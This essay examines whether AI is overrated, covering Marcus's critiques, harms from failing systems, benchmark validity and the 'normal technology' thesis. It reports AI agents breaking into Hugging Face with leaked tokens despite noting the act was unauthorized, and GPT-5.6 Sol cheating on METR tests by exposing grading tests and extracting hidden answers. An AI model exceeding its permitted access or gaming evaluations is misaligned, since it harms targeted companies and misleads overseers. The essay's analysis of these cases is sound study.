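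Coxon's resignation in September led Marcus to explain where he disagrees with people who predict extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that at least some AI companies sincerely believe in the danger. But he argues that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need some way to kill every human being, and he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would. This objection would hold even if he were wrong about LLMs. It applies only to extinction, however, and a disaster could kill millions of people without coming close to that.

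In October, Marcus (2026) asked in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* whether the technology had been worth it. The harms he listed were nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, the taking of artists' and writers' work, and a wave of computer break-ins that some people had named "Black October". On the benefits, he cited the economist Torsten Slok, who found that many of those expected weren't appearing. Marcus concluded that it was not hard to argue that generative AI had been a net detriment to society, though he acknowledged that some of his friends got a lot out of it for coding and that effects on employment had been more modest than some people expected.

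If a technology's benefits are overhyped, its balance of benefits and harms is worse than it appears, even if the hype causes none of the harms. Society may accept a given amount of fraud in exchange for a medical revolution, but not for slightly faster emails. People therefore need to know whether a technology's benefits are overrated to judge whether it is worth its risks.

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says that prices have fallen, competition has grown and profits remain elusive, much as he predicted in 2023. He cites a report that one family of Anthropic's models, Claude 5.5, cost $10 billion to develop. Sales may eventually cover that cost. If they don't, the danger would be financial, and it would be greater the more investors had overrated the technology.

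### Harm from systems that don't work

Many of the harms on Marcus's list begin with someone who means to deceive, steal or spy. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues instead studied software that hurts people while its users think they are doing their jobs. Their paper *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* begins with MIDAS, an algorithm that Michigan used to look for unemployment benefit fraud. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

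The fallacy is to assume that a system works and then argue only about whether its use is ethical. For example, audits of hiring software often check that it selects people from protected groups at at least 80% of the rate for others, but rarely test whether it picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random could pass such an audit.

Raji and her colleagues started with more than 800 incidents and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four classes.

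Some software can't work, however well it is engineered, because the data have no plausible connection to what its makers want to predict. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a program that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics answered that the only plausible connection between faces and criminality comes from bias in whom society treats as criminal.

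**Engineering failures.** In 2014 the BBC found that some international students in Britain had paid or persuaded others to sit their English exams. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for more cases. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas, although it had nobody qualified to check these results. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates applied to the roughly 34,000 tests that ETS called invalid, between 340 and 10,200 of them were wrongly classified. The paper treats this as a design failure, because the system did much more to catch cheats than to protect people who were falsely accused.

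Other systems fail after deployment, when they face questions or conditions their developers didn't prepare for. For example, one language model in Google's search engine couldn't handle negation. When someone asked what to do during a seizure, it returned advice on what *not* to do.

A vendor may fail to communicate how its system should be used. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's facial-recognition software and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that police should set the software to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. But its own promotional material had used settings of 80% or 85%, like the ACLU's test, and its advice to raise the setting was hard to find in its manuals. At least one police customer said it hadn't known it needed to change the setting.

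An error usually hurts people only when somebody acts on it, so the amount of harm depends on trust as well as accuracy. As a rough model:

people harmed = N × e × (1 − c)

Hype can increase the harm a system does even if its capability doesn't change. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, and its staff catch 90% of the mistakes. If each uncaught mistake harms one person, 50 people are harmed. If a sales pitch then persuades the agency to check so little that staff catch only 10% of the mistakes, the same tool harms 450. Even a better tool, wrong only 2% of the time, would harm 180 people under the relaxed checks, so an improvement in capability can also increase harm if people become careless.

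On this view, correcting a false claim is a safety measure. The paper notes that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. It also argues that deciding what to do about a product that doesn't work is simple, because it has no benefits to weigh against the harm.

That decision is harder for generative AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces the four classes, applies them to general-purpose systems, and says misleading advertising of these systems could become a substantial source of risk. It also warns that representative tests are hard to design, which makes it hard for researchers to say definitely whether such systems work. MIDAS performed a single task, and an auditor could check how well it did so. A chatbot can draft a good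 letter and then invent a legal precedent, so whether it "works" depends on the task the user gives it.

### When errors suit the user

Blix and Glimmer agree that false claims deserve rebuttal. But they argue that calling a tool hype is a technical judgement that can distract people from the political purpose someone is using the tool for. An inaccurate tool may still serve that purpose well.

Blix and Glimmer give the example of propaganda, mentioning AI-generated images of Donald Trump holding a red lightsaber, as the next pope and as a golden statue in Gaza. Few viewers could have mistaken these for photographs, but propaganda of this kind doesn't need to be believed. Blix and Glimmer connect the images to the political strategist Steve Bannon's phrase "flooding the zone", which they describe as stirring up so much scandal and outrage that people lose track of what is happening and feel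 unable to act. Speed and volume matter more for this than truth. They also claim that language models are inherently unable to distinguish truth from falsehood, but their example doesn't depend on that disputed claim, because even a model that could do so perfectly could produce a false picture when a user asked for one.

Surveillance is a harder case for Blix and Glimmer, because a government that wants to punish particular people would seem to need accuracy. They argue that the State Department's visa programme aims to increase deportations and reduce certain kinds of speech, and that both aims depend mainly on scale. A visa that officials cancel by mistake still adds to the number of people they can deport. By their account, agents who came to arrest the activist Mahmoud Khalil over a cancelled student visa learned that he was a permanent resident and arrested him anyway. They compare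 these tools to rubber bullets, which police forces call non-lethal but which sometimes blind or kill people, a more serious problem than the exaggerated marketing.

To deter speech, though, such a tool must find speech the government dislikes more often than chance would, even if it also catches many other people. People keep quiet because they think speaking raises their risk. If officials cancelled visas at random, staying silent would not protect a student, and she would have less reason to censor herself.

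Blix and Glimmer argue that advertising AI to investors also threatens workers, and that employers can use this threat to hold down wages. If an employer does replace staff with software, customers may accept worse work at a much lower price, as many did with IKEA furniture and fast fashion. Blix and Glimmer imagine a licensed therapist who has to oversee ten chat windows at once.

Criticism of hype seems more useful here than Blix and Glimmer allow. An empty threat works only while workers believe it, so a union that could show that the software fails could bargain from a stronger position. The comparison with IKEA gives them a better argument, because in that case the threat isn't empty. But then the software must be good enough for customers to buy what it produces, so the harm depends partly on capability. Marcus told Asia Business Daily that AI wasn't yet replacing workers on a large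 scale and that some companies were using it as an excuse to cut staff. He thought real displacement was likely within 20 years.

Blix and Glimmer accept Bender's point that talk of AI "employees" is advertising, but they want criticism to address power directly. The same demand could apply to "stochastic parrot", the phrase that Bender and her co-authors used for a language model because it recombines linguistic forms without reference to meaning. The phrase describes the software but doesn't explain who benefits or suffers from it.

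Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to think that arguments about words are also political. She traces how people have used the idea of AI to organize their understanding of the world, allocate resources and relate to each other. If the label affects decisions about who gets money and authority, challenging it also challenges those decisions. She took a similar approach in an exchange published in Cybernetic Forests' *On flocks*, explaining that she had supported another writer's attempt to criticize fascism while urging him to stop treating "AI" as a name worth reclaiming.

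If officials had to name the actual program and its error rate, they would find it harder to blame a wrongful arrest on "the AI". But they could still cancel visas, and Blix and Glimmer would want to know how better terminology would help stop them from doing so.

### Harms that need little skill

The case for separating hype from danger is strongest when software can cause harm without being very capable. MIDAS didn't need to be sophisticated to ruin Brian Russell's finances, because the state of Michigan had the power to accuse him and used it. A system also needs little capability to issue a false warning that starts a war. The harm can therefore be large or small, depending on how much power people give the system.

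Harms that require the software to succeed at something difficult, such as designing a pathogen, do depend on capability. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* concedes this when it says that anyone who fears that AI will work too well must first suppose "that it works at all". In 2022 the paper gave this as a reason to call fears of losing control "extremely premature". The logic still holds, but "premature" was a judgement about the systems of that time.

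The attack on Hugging Face involved both skill and incompetence. In an interview for Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026), Marcus said that AI systems were clearly getting more powerful, and that developers had added loops so that the systems keep trying until they get something right. But he called them "fundamentally not actually that smart", because nobody can rely on them to understand an instruction not to steal credentials. He put much of the blame on OpenAI for failing to watch them. One agent had recorded that it was attacking Hugging Face with leaked access tokens and that this was arguably unauthorized, but OpenAI had no adequate monitoring to catch it.

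Poor understanding and weak monitoring help explain why the agents went beyond their instructions and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not how the agents got into another company's systems. Less capable agents with equally careless supervisors might have broken the same rules and achieved nothing. Newton returned to the subject in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, arguing that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that they don't fully control the most advanced ones.

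Marcus can accept that without giving up his original position, because by "overrated" he meant that the tools fell well short of what companies had promised, not that they were weak. But this leaves him closer to Newton on some harms than on others. In December 2024 Marcus illustrated the danger with propaganda, deepfakes and discrimination, which don't require a system to reason well. By October 2026 his list also included the wave of break-ins. To the extent that AI helped the attackers, it was by being good at finding or exploiting weaknesses in software, which is the kind of danger Newton had in mind.

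## Whether the capabilities are overstated

Judging whether Marcus is right to call AI overrated requires measuring what the systems can do. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A company can report a benchmark score accurately and still give an exaggerated picture of its model. The training data may have included questions very like those in the test. The test may measure something narrower than its name suggests. The score may also depend on testing choices that few readers hear about.

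### Fixing an example or fixing the class of errors

Newton complained that critics kept pointing to failures that the next model fixed. Platformer quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2022 described a cycle in which critics find trivial tasks that a new model fails and conclude that such tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does them, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones. Marcus answered that training a system to fix a particular error is different from building one that stops making that kind of error.

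Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on new questions of a familiar type in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, into templates, so that software could change the names and numbers without changing the steps of the solution. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

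| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft, small) | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google, small) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. One possible reason is contamination, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data, so a model could partly remember the answers. But the drop was tiny for GPT-4o, and the larger drops are open to dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact, although those questions are only a sample. They acknowledge that other researchers, who allowed for this,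 found that the drops were not statistically significant.

The irrelevant clauses lowered the models' scores far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another question mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview calculated last year's bill instead of what the shopper should pay now.

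Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than really reasoning. One of their experiments fits Marcus's distinction well. After they trained a small Microsoft model on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, it got slightly better at such questions but worse at questions with two extra clauses.

The other results in the table are harder to explain by a general limit. Every weakness the researchers found was smaller in the stronger models, and o1-preview scored almost as well with two extra clauses as with none. The researchers also wrote that a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary as much as the models did, but they didn't measure how much pupils vary. All of these models are at least two years old, so by Bowman's standard the scores are only of historical interest. The study still shows how to test Marcus's claim,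 because the new questions don't depend on anything a critic has already published.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 another Apple team argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models, newer models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, had the same problem. The team distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models had done worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition exam, than on the 2024 edition, while people had done better. That suggests the models had seen some of the 2024 problems in training.

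The team therefore used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. The models had to write out every move. For each puzzle and size, the team analysed 25 attempts per model and in most cases allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output.

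Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. As they approached that point, the reasoning models began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had plenty of room left. When the prompt included the solution method, so that the models only had to carry it out, they failed at about the same puzzle size.

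Within days, a reply by Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that part of the test was impossible. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted every such case as a failure.

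Lawsen also blamed the Tower of Hanoi failures on the length of the answers, but this objection is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the limit. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before models reach the limit and suggests that they stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

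When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics, and he credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. More seriously, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have reproduced the program from memory. The program is therefore poor evidence that the model worked out the solution, though this won't matter to somebody who only wants the puzzle solved.

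Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model could take 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. Lawsen was therefore largely right about River Crossing. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that no single answer was long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit of seven or eight disks in two other models.

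*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the collapse, which is that small random slips accumulate. It reports tests in which the disks were labelled in random order, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, along a curve consistent with accumulating slips. By the arithmetic of LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without a slip about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only about 8% of the time. Such a model would seem to have suddenly lost the ability to reason, even though it was no worse at any single move.

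But random slips at a constant rate don't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, made its first mistake before move 50 in the 12-disk puzzle but got past move 100 in the 10-disk one.

Much newer models still have this weakness. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on predicting the next step in reasoning problems of increasing depth. Without tools, each model got only 3 of 100 problems right at a depth of 127. At 255, Sol got one right and Opus none, about what guessing would achieve. With tools, both models got all ten shallow problems right, and their accuracy held up much better as the problems got deeper.

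A company that advertises a model's reasoning should say whether the model used tools. A model's limits without tools matter much less to a customer whose agent can write and run programs. People use the same kind of help, and an accountant's mistakes without a spreadsheet don't show that she can't do arithmetic.

### What a benchmark score measures

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model can diagnose patients, and looks up its score on questions from a medical licensing exam. Each question states the relevant facts, but a patient may forget to mention the most important symptom. A model could therefore earn a very high score, even with accurate marking, and still diagnose patients badly. Researchers would then say that the exam has low construct validity as a measure of diagnosis, meaning that its scores are poor evidence of how well a model diagnoses.

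*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the University of Oxford, examined how well published benchmarks deal with this problem. The reviewers searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each benchmark's creators defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks, scored the answers and defended their conclusions.

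About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, often because they covered concepts, such as harmlessness, that have no agreed definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

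Bean and colleagues also explain how a task that looks suitable can still mislead. Students sit AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on the exam therefore doesn't predict how it would handle problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful that a good score is evidence of logical reasoning in general. Many exaggerated claims probably arise this way, when people claim more than a valid result supports.

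The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies have released without peer review. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A benchmark with weak evidence behind it may also understate an ability as easily as exaggerate it.

Tests that critics cite must also measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues advise researchers to control for unrelated skills that affect a score. The Tower of Hanoi experiments required a model to write out hundreds of moves without error as well as to plan, so a low score alone doesn't show that it couldn't plan. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two older checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, and tests of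 different abilities should not agree too closely. For example, a reasoning test would be misnamed if its scores mainly tracked scores on a vocabulary test.

The lack of statistics matters most when somebody announces that a new model has taken the lead. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives results for 100 questions from a workshop. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 90, and Astra's Pro mode, which ought to be stronger, answered 88. Each had only one attempt. If the questions are a sample from a larger set of similar questions, a score near 90 has a standard error of about three points, so these results can't show which model is best.

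A single score doesn't show how consistently a model answers correctly. The same researchers had earlier given Claude Opus 4.7 twenty attempts at each of 100 questions. It was right in 15% of its attempts, but it solved 44 of the questions at least once. An advertisement could truthfully cite the 44, though a customer who needed a dependable answer would care more about the 15%.

### Two scores on one day

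ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of how test conditions affect a score. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and the rules by experiment. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. To play, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it each position, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember.

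ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for every company's models. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI's headline score for Astra was 99.9%, but Astra's best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
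|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with its own memory features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and without those features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), posted about five weeks earlier, explains why memory matters so much. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

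OpenAI's objection was reasonable because customers use the models with these features switched on, though OpenAI also benefits from a harness that raises its scores. ARC Prize now reports both the Standard score, which is better for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter score, which is better for judging what a customer can get the product to do. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness too.

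Press coverage misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own reports had done this. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That gain is 55 points instead of 92, which is still remarkable for two models released eight weeks apart.

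TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol also had retained reasoning and summaries when it scored 38.3% on the public games. Astra's 99.9% came from different games, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they make it unlikely that memory features alone account for Astra's result, without any improvement in the model.

Comparisons with people should also include the test conditions. When OpenAI launched Astra, it quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter harness needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public for this comparison without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike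 much of the real world.

### Three estimates for one model

Even when everyone uses the same harness, a score can depend on what the testers count as success. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of finishing. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

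In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to do this for GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with that setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

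METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far longer than any task in the suite.

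The lowest figure is the most useful for an employer, who wants working software and not a way around the checks. A security researcher might read the same attempts differently, since finding and exploiting a hidden weakness is also a skill. A test that counts cheating as failure can therefore fairly measure a model's usefulness at work while understating its ability to break into computer systems.

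METR looked at other evidence, including the long-term trend and scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Errors that hide ability

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of programming ability, shows that a single benchmark can both overstate and understate what a model can do. It gives a model a real bug report and uses automatic tests to check the repair. An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so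 a model could have lost up to 16 percentage points for correct repairs. The total score doesn't show how far the two errors cancelled out.

A low score can also be accurate but quickly go out of date. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the ARC series, asks a solver to infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. Scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to over 90% in July 2026. Developers had time to train on similar puzzles, so the rise may exaggerate how much the models improved at other tasks. Even so, the 3.0% score turned out not to be a lasting limit.

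Models improved even faster on the Leipzig questions. In the first stage of testing, 41 of the 100 were too hard for every model. Four months after the workshop, four models each answered at least 85 correctly in a single attempt.

People who design tests to expose the limits of AI have been surprised too. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With its own memory features, Astra used about half as many actions per level as people did, on average. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

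Optimists have also made bad forecasts, as Hinton did about radiologists, but he was predicting what would happen to a profession, which depends on much more than whether a machine can read a scan. Predictions that models would keep failing a test have a worse record than predictions that they would soon pass it, at least on the benchmarks described here. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the true balance could be less one-sided.

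Marcus's own forecast is harder to score. He told Newton that AI would definitely improve, but that any improvement in generative AI would probably come from developers adding something beyond more data and computing power. They have since made many such additions. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate experiment, it wrote its own maze solver and search programs for the games. Marcus could count this as support because ordinary programs did part of the work, but a language model wrote those programs, for games it hadn't seen before. Unless he says in advance which additions would count against him, almost any success could fit his prediction.

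### Which claims survive

The broadest criticism, that language models only repeat what they have memorised, is no longer credible. Some test questions do appear in the training data, and this has probably raised many scores, but it can't easily explain how a model learns the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. There is also no good evidence of a fixed limit just above what the models can do now. Critics have too often announced such limits based on tests that later models passed.

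Marcus's complaint about classes of error still holds in a narrower form. Models without tools still lose accuracy over long chains of exact steps, and the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found has persisted through several generations of models. Marketing such a model as a dependable replacement for a calculator or a database would exaggerate its abilities. The complaint applies much less to an agent that can write a program to carry out the exact steps and check the result.

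Claims that a high score proves general intelligence are still overstated. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made that point about AGI, and ARC Prize says the same of its own benchmark. Reports of human parity or sudden leaps also deserve suspicion when they leave out the harness, the number of attempts or how cheating was handled. Once those details are included, the achievement is often smaller than the headline suggested, though in Astra's case it was still large.

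Companies have the most room to exaggerate about reliability. Claude Opus 4.7's results on the Leipzig questions would disappoint a customer who paid for one answer and could not check it, but they would bother an attacker who can keep retrying much less.

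## Whether the capabilities matter as much as claimed

A model can answer correctly and reliably and still change very little, because something other than the lack of an answer may have been delaying the work. People who make this second charge of hype expect generative AI to affect work and the economy less, more slowly or in different ways than companies claim.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will change society slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to change most jobs, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control throughout.

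### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often confuse. Invention produces a new method, such as the LLM, and innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require organisations, laws and habits to change. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, list obstacles and a way to measure progress for each stage.

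| Stage | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | A system can do a task, but not reliably enough to sell | Trials of professionals using the tool |
| Adoption | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change | Economic statistics |

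Invention has been fast, though perhaps not as fast as the volume of research suggests. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on the pace of invention, because they think the stages after invention would be slow even if it sped up without limit.

They illustrate the difficulty of innovation with a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis first. Self-driving cars faced a different obstacle. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing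 against itself, but a car can't learn by crashing thousands of times on public roads. The cars' developers had to expand their trials cautiously, which took more than two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that write out intermediate steps, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on any given day. Both figures are now old, but the distinction between access and use still matters, because a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight but can't make them reorganise their work around it.

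Electricity is their main example of slow diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned the whole building around production lines and changed how they managed and trained workers.

The comparison with electricity is strongest where a mistake has serious consequences or a product has to fit into a complicated organisation. It is weaker for software, which a programmer can test in seconds and copy for free. AI may also speed up the later stages, for example by writing the code that connects a model to a company's old database. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that writing the code is rarely the hard part, and that it takes longer to get permission to use the database or to persuade three departments to change their procedures.

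### What would count against the thesis

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood their view. They never claimed that capabilities would stop improving, so a model's strength or weakness neither supports nor refutes their thesis. They also admitted that people who share their basic outlook find the thesis almost tautological.

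If no new model can refute a claim, it has to be tested another way. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Narayanan conceded that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Today's agents do many of the things such an assistant would do, but people could argue for a long time about whether they do them reliably enough, so evidence about use and output is a fairer test.

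*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. That may explain why people share it, but it isn't evidence against the thesis.

### Resilience

If harm comes from how people use AI rather than from its existence in a laboratory, society has many chances to prevent or limit that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means acting in advance to make harm from a shock less likely and less severe. Their proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders, such as software companies, in adopting AI.

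Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading by restricting who can build or obtain powerful models. A government that expects an uncontrollable superintelligence has good reason to concentrate the technology in a few hands. But if AI is a normal technology, concentrating it makes other dangers worse, because a few companies gain more power and defenders lose access to the best tools. They don't think a compromise between these policies would work, and prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right.

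*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, clarified the argument in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson sums up the argument as a list of things that are normal for a new technology, including bubbles, monopolies and an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. He accepted the argument about jobs but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify preventing companies from selling some products.

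In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they rely on slow diffusion in their argument about jobs but not in their argument about misuse. A hospital has to buy a tool, test it and train its staff, while an attacker can start using it the same afternoon. The risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. So someone can think AI's economic importance is overrated for now and still be alarmed by what criminals could do with it.

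They doubt that restrictions would help for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather see makers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, and experts use AI to find security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do.

The weakness of this policy is that defenders face delays that attackers avoid. A small hospital may need years to replace insecure software. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has been poor at the sustained coordination that resilience requires, and that many systems are at real risk. They also accept that outside testing of models before release could give defenders more time. A few months' delay may therefore be worth more than they suggest, if defenders use the time.

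### Where they agree with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that also appeared in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass people. Its authors include the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Both sides listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025.

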